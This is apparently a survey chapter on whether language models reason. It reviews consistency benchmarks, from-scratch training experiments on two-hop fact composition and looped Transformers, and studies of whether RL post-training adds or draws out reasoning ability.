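### Whether such failures disprove reasoning

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) concluded from the model's errors that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning", despite flashes of brilliance. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about 2024 models. The argument is that a system whose answers change with irrelevant details can't be applying logical rules, so its correct answers must come from the problems' resemblance to its training data.

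Occasional failures are weak evidence that a model never reasons. A model could apply the right rule most of the time but fail to apply it when the numbers are large or the answer is unusual. The cipher results fit this explanation better than a complete lack of the skill, because GPT-4 decoded some improbable sentences correctly, which copying familiar text wouldn't produce.

People's reasoning also depends on content. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check that every vowel has an even number on its back. Most don't realize they need to turn over the 7 as well as the A. But when the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults, and the cards show a beer, a soft drink, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, most people correctly check the beer and the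 16-year-old, even though the logic is identical. Few would say that people who fail the first version can't reason, so sensitivity to content isn't enough to prove that a model doesn't reason.

This comparison doesn't show that models reason as people do. McCoy and colleagues warn against evaluating models as if they were human, and we wouldn't expect a person who knows a cipher to be four times as accurate on ordinary sentences as on odd ones.

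Another reply is that failures cited as proof of a basic limit have repeatedly disappeared in later models. Adding two clauses lowered Gemma 2 9B's score to 41.8%, but o1-preview, released the same year, scored 94.0%. By 2026, adding truly irrelevant sentences caused no measurable drop. Better training shouldn't have removed these errors if they came from something language models can't do in principle.

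This reply has two limits. Developers can train on published failures, so the disappearance of a particular error doesn't show that a model has learned the general rule, and researchers keep finding new failures. The reply still counts heavily against Arkoudas's strongest claim, but less against the milder one that models are less consistent than their best answers suggest.

### Right once and right every time

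To measure this inconsistency directly, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 easy questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, along with three variants of each that changed the names, details or pictures but kept the logic. They gave each of the 544 prompts to 18 models six times, then estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times in a row.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, math and symbols | All 16 correct, vision |
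|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The best five models answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly in one try but average 86% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 tries to be correct. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on certain prompts. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three. A model that lacked the skill should have failed on all four, so something about that variant must have caused the failures.

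These scores understate how reliable the models are on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual human testers, working without tools, got 91% of the original 136 questions right. In a larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved.

The researchers estimate that 73% of the remaining wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often a position or direction (31%) or the number of objects (23%). The estimate relies on another model's labels, though a second model gave nearly the same share. These errors are weak evidence about whether a model can combine steps, because a model that miscounts the mugs in a picture will answer incorrectly however well it reasons afterward.

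The textual errors are more relevant to the dispute. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of an altered question, such as a well-known riddle with a crucial detail changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues would expect this kind of mistake, but it occurred in less than 1% of all attempts, even though the questions were chosen to cause failures. Slips in simple text procedures, such as editing a string of letters, came mostly from the smallest models. In about a third of these slips, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different final answer.

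Extra reasoning before the answer helped with text much more than with images. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for getting all 16 tries right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on math and symbols, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, got 84% of single tries right at high effort and 55% with no hidden reasoning. It got all 16 tries right for 45% of the question groups at high effort and 8% with no hidden reasoning.

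## Training models from scratch on known facts

When researchers test a pre-trained model on a two-hop question, they can rarely be sure that the answer wasn't in its training text. Some avoid this problem by writing the text themselves and training a new network on it. Because they know every sentence the network was trained on, they can test it on conclusions the text never stated. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether pre-training is the reason models fail to combine facts.

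### Six rules in an artificial language

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) objected in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* that oLMpics, then a few months old, can't show whether a model that correctly fills in "larger" inferred the answer or saw it in its training data.

They therefore pre-trained BERT from scratch, by ordinary blank-filling, on short facts made of meaningless strings. The vocabulary had 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes. Each training text followed one of six rules, and the researchers held out a tenth of the conclusions as a test. To test symmetry, for example, the training text might include the equivalent of "Barack married Michelle", and the model had to complete "Michelle married ___". The prompt didn't repeat the premise, so the model had to recall it from training and apply the rule.

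| Rule | Example in real words | Precision on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Birds can fly, so birds are able to fly | 98.3% |
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.4% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.5% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5% |
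| Composition | Tigers are faster than sheep and sheep than snails, so tigers are faster than snails | 0.01% |

BERT correctly completed more than 99.9% of the training facts under every rule, so it had learned the premises. Composition is the only rule that needs two premises. BERT's score on it was no better than picking one of the 5,000 entities at random (0.02%), and longer training didn't improve it.

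The high scores are less impressive than they look because BERT learned to swap subject and object for every relation in the text, including those the researchers had filled with random pairs. When the researchers added relations that never run in both directions, BERT recognised only 15% of the held-out cases as one-way.

Kassner and colleagues suggest that composition failed because remembering two facts is harder than remembering one. The way they generated the text may be another reason. They drew each chain at random, so a fact like "sheep are faster than snails" usually belonged to a single chain. If they held out that chain's conclusion for testing, the model never saw the fact used as a second step during training. Later experiments suggest that seeing facts used this way matters a great deal.

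In a second attempt, the researchers sorted entities into groups of ten whose members behave alike, as if every plane were faster than every car and every car faster than every bike. Precision on composition then peaked at 76%, and they concluded that BERT can learn two-hop rules when the facts have a rich enough structure. But they held out a random tenth of the conclusions, so if the text stated that a certain plane is faster than nine of the ten bikes, a model could predict the tenth by similarity without using any facts about cars.

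Kassner and colleagues also tested some of the rules on the standard BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The models were consistent about which countries border each other in 152 cases and inconsistent in 2. They were consistent about which of two planets is larger in 9 cases and inconsistent in 36. Encyclopedias list every country's neighbours, so the models may have just memorized the borders.

### 100,000 invented people

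Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, ran a larger experiment of this kind with plain English text. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Each person has one friend and one enemy, which allows two-hop questions such as "When was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" The training text contains five paraphrased biographies of each person, with the facts in different orders, because models otherwise have trouble retrieving the facts.

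The researchers split the people into two groups of 50,000. The training text contains biographies of both groups, plus sentences that combine facts about different people in the exposed group. The friends and enemies of people in the unexposed group are also in that group, so no one in it appears in the combined sentences.

The nine formats for the extra text are either English sentences or structured records with markers for the person, the relation and the value. Some name the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and others leave out Delia Crane. Karmim and colleagues pre-trained a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design on each mixture. They then fine-tuned it on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group. The model had to answer without writing out intermediate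 steps. Scores are percentages of exact matches.

| Extra text in pre-training | Exposed group: one fact | Exposed group: two hops | Unexposed group: one fact | Unexposed group: two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Records of single facts | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences, bridge left out | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Sentences, bridge named | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Records, bridge left out | 96 | 71 | 40 | 1 |
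| Records, bridge named | 97 | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| Records, both versions | 98 | 69 | 48 | 1 |
| Sentences, both versions | 89 | 68 | 79 | 1 |
| Sentences and records, both versions | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |
| All formats | 98 | 71 | 80 | 1 |

Trained on biographies alone, the network recalled 97% of the single facts but answered only about 1% of the two-hop questions correctly. No format raised two-hop accuracy for the unexposed group. Even when the network answered both parts of a question about this group correctly, it never answered the combined question correctly, a compositionality gap of 100%.

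Some of the unexposed group's failures came simply from poor recall of single facts. In most formats, the extra text took up 70% of each training batch, which left less room for biographies, and the group's single-fact recall fell as low as 37%. The rows where recall stayed at 75% or more give a fairer comparison, and the two-hop score is just as low there.

Naming the bridge entity didn't help by itself, probably because it removes the need for a second hop. Once the text mentions Delia Crane, the network can predict "Ashford" from her name alone.

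The exposed group's 76% is harder to interpret because the network may have memorised the answers. The researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they drew the combined text from the whole exposed group, so pre-training may have included the statement that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. Two other results also suggest memorisation. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% even for the exposed group. The best format scored 76% on all the two-hop questions but 60% on those where the network had answered both parts correctly. A network that chains two facts should do better when it knows both. Karmim and colleagues think the extra text taught associations about particular people, not a reusable procedure.

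Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can't combine facts about someone unless its pre-training included text that combines facts about that person. This held throughout their experiment, including in a repeat with a Llama-style network of the same size. But the largest network they trained had 774 million parameters, less than 1/200 of GPT-3's, and they tested the larger sizes only without the extra text. They argue that size wouldn't matter because no number of parameters can supply a missing training signal. The networks also trained on the same 60 million tokens of biographies about 650 times, while web text mentions a fact in many different settings. They leave open whether related facts that happen to appear close together in long documents could have the same effect as their combined sentences.

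### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

The invented biographies test a network on facts it has stored. If it identifies the bridge entity too late, it has already passed the layers that hold the second fact. In principle, this problem doesn't arise when the facts are in the prompt, because every layer can draw on the text. Once the network has found the right name in one sentence, it can match that name to its mention in another at any later layer.

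Allen-Zhu's birth-year test is the largest controlled study of facts given in the prompt. Most of the networks were trained on 1 trillion tokens of filtered web text, and one run at the largest size, 8 billion parameters, costs about $100,000. Allen-Zhu didn't write this text, but all the networks were trained on the same corpus, and the names and years in the test are random, so the answers can't have appeared in the training data.

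The networks could find a year in the text but had difficulty with the second hop. When the prompt stated the year directly and used the same final wording, every network trained on 1 trillion tokens recalled it 99.1% to 100% of the time. The two-hop version is just seven sentences long, but only the largest Transformers clearly beat guessing, at about 50%.

Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so 50% is well above what luck could produce. A network would score 50% if it made both hops on a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest, or if it always ruled out one of the three years and guessed between the other two. Awkward wording probably doesn't explain the failures, because the results changed little when Allen-Zhu tried other phrasings, put three worked examples in the prompt, or replaced birth years with cities, colleges or full dates.

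Karmim and colleagues, by contrast, write that the failures on stored facts don't extend to facts in the context, citing earlier work by Allen-Zhu among others. In that work, networks that struggled to use stored knowledge did better once they had written it down, which turned the task into one about facts in the text. This shows that facts in the prompt are easier to use than stored ones, but not that a network trained on web text can chain two facts from the prompt without writing anything.

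Differences in training text probably explain most of the disagreement. In Allen-Zhu's synthetic experiments, where the training text is full of multi-hop puzzles, a Transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters learned a multi-hop retrieval task almost perfectly. Networks about 80 times larger, trained on web text, mostly failed. Llama 3 8B did better than those networks on a similar test, perhaps partly because it was trained on about 15 times as much text. Networks seem to learn to look up a name in a prompt easily from the right text but slowly from ordinary text.

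### Using the same layers twice

Zhang and colleagues, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside small networks to find out why stored facts are so much harder. Their artificial world has 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The training text includes all the facts, plus 273,600 two-hop examples that use only 95% of them. The other 5% are unexposed, like Karmim and colleagues' second group.

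A standard eight-layer Transformer failed only on questions whose second fact was unexposed, however long it trained. It usually represented the bridge entity by its fifth layer, so it was completing the first hop.

The researchers trace the failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When a network learns that sheep are faster than snails, its lower layers find "snails", and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to take "sheep" and look up the second fact, which they have never done for an unexposed fact. Two tests support this explanation. First, a linear formula could predict the last layer's vector from the fifth layer's almost perfectly for single facts, which suggests that the layers in between did little, but it was less accurate for two-hop questions. Second, when the researchers further trained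 only the upper layers on unexposed single facts presented as internal vectors, accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially without any new two-hop examples.

A looped Transformer addresses the problem differently. It runs the same layers twice, so what the network learned about single facts for the first pass is also available on the second. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a looped GPT-style network scored 97% when only the second fact was unexposed and 84% when both facts were. A looped Llama-style network scored 83% and 54% in the same two cases. On real facts written as natural sentences, the two designs scored between 62% and 79% on the same kinds of question.

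Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ran the same comparison on a dataset of the same size. An ordinary eight-layer network never combined unexposed facts, but a four-layer network run twice, which takes the same amount of computation, did so after about 7,000 passes through the data. With four loops, this took about 2,000 passes. On longer chains, adding loops at test time let networks answer questions with more hops than they had trained on, though too many loops made their answers worse.

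Since the training text was identical, these results show that the architecture matters. They are limited, however, because Kohli and colleagues trained their networks to predict only the final answer of each example, whereas language models learn by predicting every word.

### Changing only the text

Venuto and Venuto (2026) showed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* that changing the training text can enable an ordinary Transformer to combine unexposed facts. They trained a standard eight-layer network in a smaller world of 200 entities and repeated each single fact with a meaningless placeholder token, which moved the relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. The two-hop examples still used only exposed facts. After long training, the network answered essentially all the two-hop questions about unexposed facts, whereas its accuracy stayed near zero without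 the extra format.

They then removed one ingredient at a time. When only the unexposed facts appeared in the new format, the network failed, so it seems to need exposed facts in that format too, to connect it with the two-hop examples. When the new format covered only some of the unexposed facts, the network had partial success, but none in a larger world. Without any two-hop examples, the network failed even on exposed facts.

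This weakens Karmim and colleagues' conclusion. The unexposed facts never appeared in a combined example, yet the network could combine them once it was trained to look them up in the second position. The method does not carry over directly to training language models, because it relies on every question in this small language having the same length and order, and English has no fixed position for the second fact.

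Another change to the text is the identity bridge, which adds examples that map each bridge entity to itself. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a heavily simplified network trained on single facts, two-hop reasoning emerges if and only if these examples are included. They teach the network to represent an entity in the same way whether it is the result of one fact or the start of another. The effect is fragile in practice. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that it weakened as the dataset became more complex, though stronger regularization (pressure towards simpler weights) restored much of it. Venuto and Venuto's network didn't learn to combine facts at all when they used identity examples in place of two-hop examples.

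### Predicting every word or only the answer

Lialin and colleagues had blamed the pre-training objective for the failures on oLMpics. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested that claim by training the same network on the same text with two objectives. One was to predict every token, as in a language model, and the other was to predict only the answer at the end of each sentence. The text describes two separate worlds of 500 entities each. It contains all 10,000 single facts, but its 10,000 two-hop sentences are all about one world. The test consists of two-hop questions about the other world.

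An ordinary Transformer and a plain looped one correctly answered at most 1.2% of the test questions under either objective, so the choice of objective does not explain their failure.

The looped network's failure seems to contradict the earlier successes, but a difference in the amount of practice probably explains it. Zhang and Chen used two to four two-hop sentences for each fact about the practised world, while Kohli and colleagues used about 6.8 per fact. The two worlds also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio.

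To compare the objectives, Zhang and Chen had to build a network that could succeed. *DiscoLoop* (2026) had reported that after the first pass, a plain looped network often identifies the bridge entity but represents it in a form that the second pass can't use well. Inserting the entity's ordinary input vector, the one used when its name appears in text, nearly closed the gap without more training. Zhang and Chen built this step into a looped network called Baton. When they passed on the unconverted internal vector instead, the network still identified the bridge entity in at least 99.9% of the questions but answered no more than 3% of them correctly.

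They compared the two objectives on one version of Baton, with six runs for each. The table gives average accuracy on questions about the unpractised world, with the range over the runs in brackets.

| Training objective | Highest accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Predict only the answer | 99% (98–100) | 99% (96–100) |
| Predict every token | 78% (50–98) | 49% (14–86) |

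Predicting every token taught the network to combine unexposed facts, which contradicts the strong claim that word prediction can't teach composition, at least for this network. The ability then faded, which shows that the objective also has a drawback. As its accuracy fell, the network still answered every single-fact question about the unpractised world and usually still found the bridge entity, but it could no longer complete the second hop.

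Some of the damage comes from predicting things the text doesn't determine. After "the mother of Ann's", the next word could name any relation that the mother has, such as her birthplace or employer, and the network learns which of them the training text happens to mention. Zhang and Chen replaced each of these targets with the frequencies in the text, which removed the randomness of individual examples, and the final accuracy rose from 49% to 73%. They then used targets that treat all entities alike, so that the network gained nothing by memorising the frequencies, but the accuracy still declined. It stayed at 99% or more only when they also stopped training on the words before the answer in two-hop sentences. They don't know why training on those words does harm.

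### Which cause matters most

The three explanations are compatible, and the experiments with stored facts suggest that the failure occurs only when two of the causes are present together. An ordinary Transformer stores a fact only in the layers where it was useful during training, and ordinary text rarely makes a less common fact useful as a second step. In small worlds, changing either the layers or the text was enough to prevent the failure, but changing only the objective was not.

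When the facts are in the prompt, the evidence points more clearly to the training text as the cause of failure. Allen-Zhu compared Transformers, three kinds of linear model and hybrids of the two, and none could reliably do two-hop reasoning after training on web text. A small Transformer could when its training text included practice at it.

The same account may explain some results for deployed models. They combine facts far more often when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. People often write about the capital, language or president of the country where something happened, but sentences that connect two facts through an unnamed year must be much rarer. Nobody has counted such sentences in a real training corpus and compared the counts with a model's two-hop scores, so this explanation is a guess.

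Architecture matters more if developers can't supply enough training examples that combine facts. The number of possible two-hop combinations grows much faster than the number of facts, so no text will cover them all, and a looped network, which reuses its layers, may need fewer examples. *DiscoLoop* also reports gains from its method in pre-training on open-domain text, but most evidence for looped networks comes from artificial facts.

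Allen-Zhu recommends mixing simple retrieval and multi-hop examples into pre-training well before the first trillion tokens. The study doesn't test this advice, because all 64 networks were trained on the same kind of web text. A direct test would train two 8-billion-parameter Transformers on the same corpus, adding a small share of such examples for one of them, and then ask both the birth-year question with new wording and new kinds of fact.

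## Whether later training adds reasoning or draws it out

The models that reason best have all had post-training, which can raise scores greatly, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Either post-training teaches models to reason, or they learn to reason in pre-training and post-training makes the ability dependable. If the second is true, a base model's low score is weak evidence about what pre-training can teach.

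### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. GRPO, a widely used version, gives each solution a weight that depends on its reward r, which is 1 or 0:

weight = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

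If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on the problems beyond a model's current ability.

RL of this kind can therefore only reinforce solutions that the model already writes occasionally. This is a reason to expect it to draw out existing abilities rather than add new ones, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that improves on easier problems may start to solve harder ones too.

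### Many attempts at the same problem

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Over 256 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives it a 92% chance of at least one success.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can rank two models differently. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second is three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the first solves practically every problem within 256 attempts.

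*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL makes base models more like the second model. The table shows the paper's results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, at several points during RL. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems, and MATH500 contains easier competition problems.

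| RL training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) more than doubled the score on a single attempt, but it didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts, and longer training reduced that number. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

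Some of these successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that the model could guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model wrote at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. On the hardest school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, it did so for 24 of 25.

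This is good evidence that a base model can fail a problem on one attempt and still be able to solve it. But pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct, and without the answer key the model may have no way to pick out the correct one. RL made correct solutions much more frequent, which matters a great deal on long tasks.

The finding also doesn't explain away every failure of base models. Allen-Zhu's models had to choose among three birth years without writing any steps. Ten random guesses would include the right year 98% of the time, so a high pass@k on that test wouldn't be evidence of reasoning.

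### Changing only how answers are sampled

If RL mostly makes a model's better solutions more frequent, a different way of sampling might do the same without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually the fourth. This widens the gap between probable and improbable answers.

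The usual method, low-temperature sampling, sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 40% and leads to a single answer, and another has a probability of 60% and leads to three answers with 20% each. If low-temperature sampling squares the probability of each word, the weights are 0.4² and 0.6², and it picks the second word 69% of the time. If power sampling squares the probability of each whole answer, the weights are 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², and it picks the first word 57% of the time, because that word leads to the most probable answer.

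Computing this exactly would require the probability of every possible answer. Karan and Du instead have the model write a passage, then rewrite everything after a randomly chosen position. They accept or reject the new version according to how probable it is. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose RL-trained version was fine-tuned only on mathematics.

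| Method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After RL | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The base model nearly matched its RL-trained version in mathematics and science and slightly beat it in programming. Much of the improvement came from low temperature alone, so a base model's score can depend heavily on a setting unrelated to its training. Later work has mainly reduced the computation the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original on 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mainly where the model is uncertain.

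The advantage doesn't seem to extend to harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that power sampling gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling on recent AIME problems. On MATH500 it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL, though their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which left less to gain.

To find out what RL had changed, they then had the base version of Qwen3-4B answer 120 AIME problems while an RL-trained version ran alongside. Wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the RL-trained model's token. This affected only about 4% of the tokens, but it raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL-trained model's 19.3%.

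The first token was always borrowed, because the RL-trained model tended to begin with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word and continue on its own raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. But inserting "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate how the RL-trained model wrote it before checking its work, lowered the score to 4.5%.

The base model wrote 96% of each improved answer, so it already had most of the necessary skills. It chose poorly at a few points, such as when deciding whether to stop and check. Using its own most probable tokens at those points scored 14.7%, so the RL-trained model's choices were better, and RL had probably added some skill at making them.

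With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the RL-trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that no finite number of attempts can show whether RL creates solutions that the base model could never write.

### Problems the base model never solved

The argument that later training adds ability depends on trained models solving problems that the base model keeps failing. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper cited by Cai and colleagues, reported that longer, carefully controlled RL expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that 450 steps of training narrowed that range, but left open whether much larger training runs could overtake the base model.

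Cai and colleagues tried to help models learn from problems where every attempt fails, which leaves RL no successes to reinforce. They gave five models 256 attempts at each training problem, then trained each model on a small number of teacher-written solutions to problems at the edge of its ability or just beyond it. They then ran ordinary RL and repeated the whole cycle three times. Average pass@256 on the test problems rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with RL alone.

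The base models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable after later training. This count overstates the gain, because a base model would solve some of the 538 if it tried again. A problem that a model has a 0.3% chance of solving per attempt has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. The total number of unsolved problems is a fairer measure. It fell from 538 to 350, so the trained models must also have failed at least 38 problems that the base models had solved.

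The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 on a single attempt, while a base version of the same model scored 76.0% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A short limit on answer length or strict formatting rules could cause such a difference, in which case part of the improvement may be better formatting.

Even if the gains are real, some of the new ability may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained to imitate long written solutions from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Later training can therefore add abilities when it uses outside solutions, which makes it less surprising that base models lack those abilities.

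### Equal knowledge, unequal composition

A model may also solve more problems after training because it recalls facts more reliably. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to hold knowledge constant. They built questions from 79 historical facts, such as the telephone's invention in 1876, and asked models which of two events came first, how several events ranked in time, or which event fell within an interval. A question counted only if the model reliably recalled each fact across several phrasings and answered each part correctly. This is a stricter version of the compositionality gap. The models could write up to four short sentences before answering.

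Two of the models answered single-fact questions about equally well. Qwen3-8B, which Yu and colleagues classify as trained by RL with checkable answers, got 87.7% right, and DeepHermes-3, which was trained to imitate written solutions, got 88.0%. Qwen3-8B failed none of its 17 questions about two events, while DeepHermes-3 failed nine of its 19, or 47%. Luck alone would rarely produce so large a gap, even with so few questions. However, the two models came from different base models, so pre-training could be the cause.

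Yu and colleagues therefore trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways on the same questions about two and four events. The table gives percentages.

| Further training | Single facts right | Failures, two events | Failures, four events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 12.0 | 69.8 |
| Imitating answers only | 85.3 | 19.0 | 63.8 |
| Imitating written solutions | 85.8 | 23.5 | 76.9 |
| RL | 87.1 | 4.2 | 24.5 |

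RL clearly helped the model to combine facts without improving its knowledge of them. Imitating solutions didn't help, perhaps because this training was brief, but it did in Yue and colleagues' comparison. The benefit of RL was narrow, though. The model still failed questions about eight events 74% of the time, compared with 81% before training. When a longer training run included questions of that length, the failure rate fell to 36%.

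When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason for up to 16,000 tokens, it corrected 23 of the 32 failures they rechecked. Much of the ability was therefore already available when the model could write more, which supports the view that later training draws out reasoning, at least for these questions.

The base models never reached the composition test. Llama 3 8B was right on 0.0% of the single-fact questions, Mistral 7B on 5.1% and Qwen2.5-7B on 14.2%. Yu and colleagues treat this as missing knowledge, but it is hard to believe that Llama 3 8B had learned none of these famous dates. The low scores may instead reflect the prompt, which required answers inside formatting tags that base models have had little practice producing.

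The paper's own results support this explanation. After RL, Mistral 7B passed the knowledge checks on 34 questions about four events and answered all 34 correctly. Rewarding correct final answers teaches dates slowly, so the model probably knew many of them before RL. The base models' scores are therefore not evidence that pre-training failed to teach the facts or how to combine them.

### Practice at combining skills

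*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that few studies have tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned only separately. The results of those studies conflict. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the problems were chains of algebra exercises, each using the result of the one before. Although the model could do each part, RL improved it on chains of three to five parts only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. In a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, however, RL taught a model to combine skills it already had.

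RL seems to extend a model's ability to combine reasoning steps once it has had some practice. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three than models trained on the separate problems. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

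In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on and some games whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure, but they still had difficulty with certain lopsided structures.

The need for some initial examples matches the experiments on small networks, which learned to chain facts only after seeing facts used that way. It also fits Allen-Zhu's advice to include such examples early in pre-training. If a base model fails, its pre-training text may have had no such examples, and RL can't easily make up for that.

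### Writing out steps by default

Post-training can also raise scores by changing how a model responds when it gets no instructions on how to answer. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, tested leading models from December 2023 and August 2024 on PrOntoQA, a test of deduction. The 300 true-or-false questions needed one to three steps and included irrelevant statements and premises that are false in the real world, so models couldn't rely on general knowledge. Random guessing would score 50%.

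The table shows accuracy in percent. The last three rows come from a follow-up by the same researchers, *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025).

| Model | No instructions | Tokens written | Told to reason step by step | Also shown a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83 | 2 | 75 | 94 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93 | 300 | 93 | 93 |
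| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 83 | 316 | 84 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73 | 88 | 86 | 92 |
| o3 (2025) | 97 | 891 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 99 | 214 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 94 | 1,812 | 96 | 92 |

Without instructions, GPT-4 usually wrote only "True" or "False", while GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, which lets a network do more computation before it answers. With a worked example added to its prompt, GPT-4 did as well as the 2024 models. McGinness and Baumgartner concluded that nearly all the progress from GPT-4 to the 2024 models came from writing out steps by default, because of either training or hidden instructions, and that reasoning ability had stopped improving.

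That is slightly too strong, because telling GPT-4 to reason step by step without an example lowered its score to 75%. Writing steps wasn't enough, so GPT-4o must also have written better steps when it had no example to follow.

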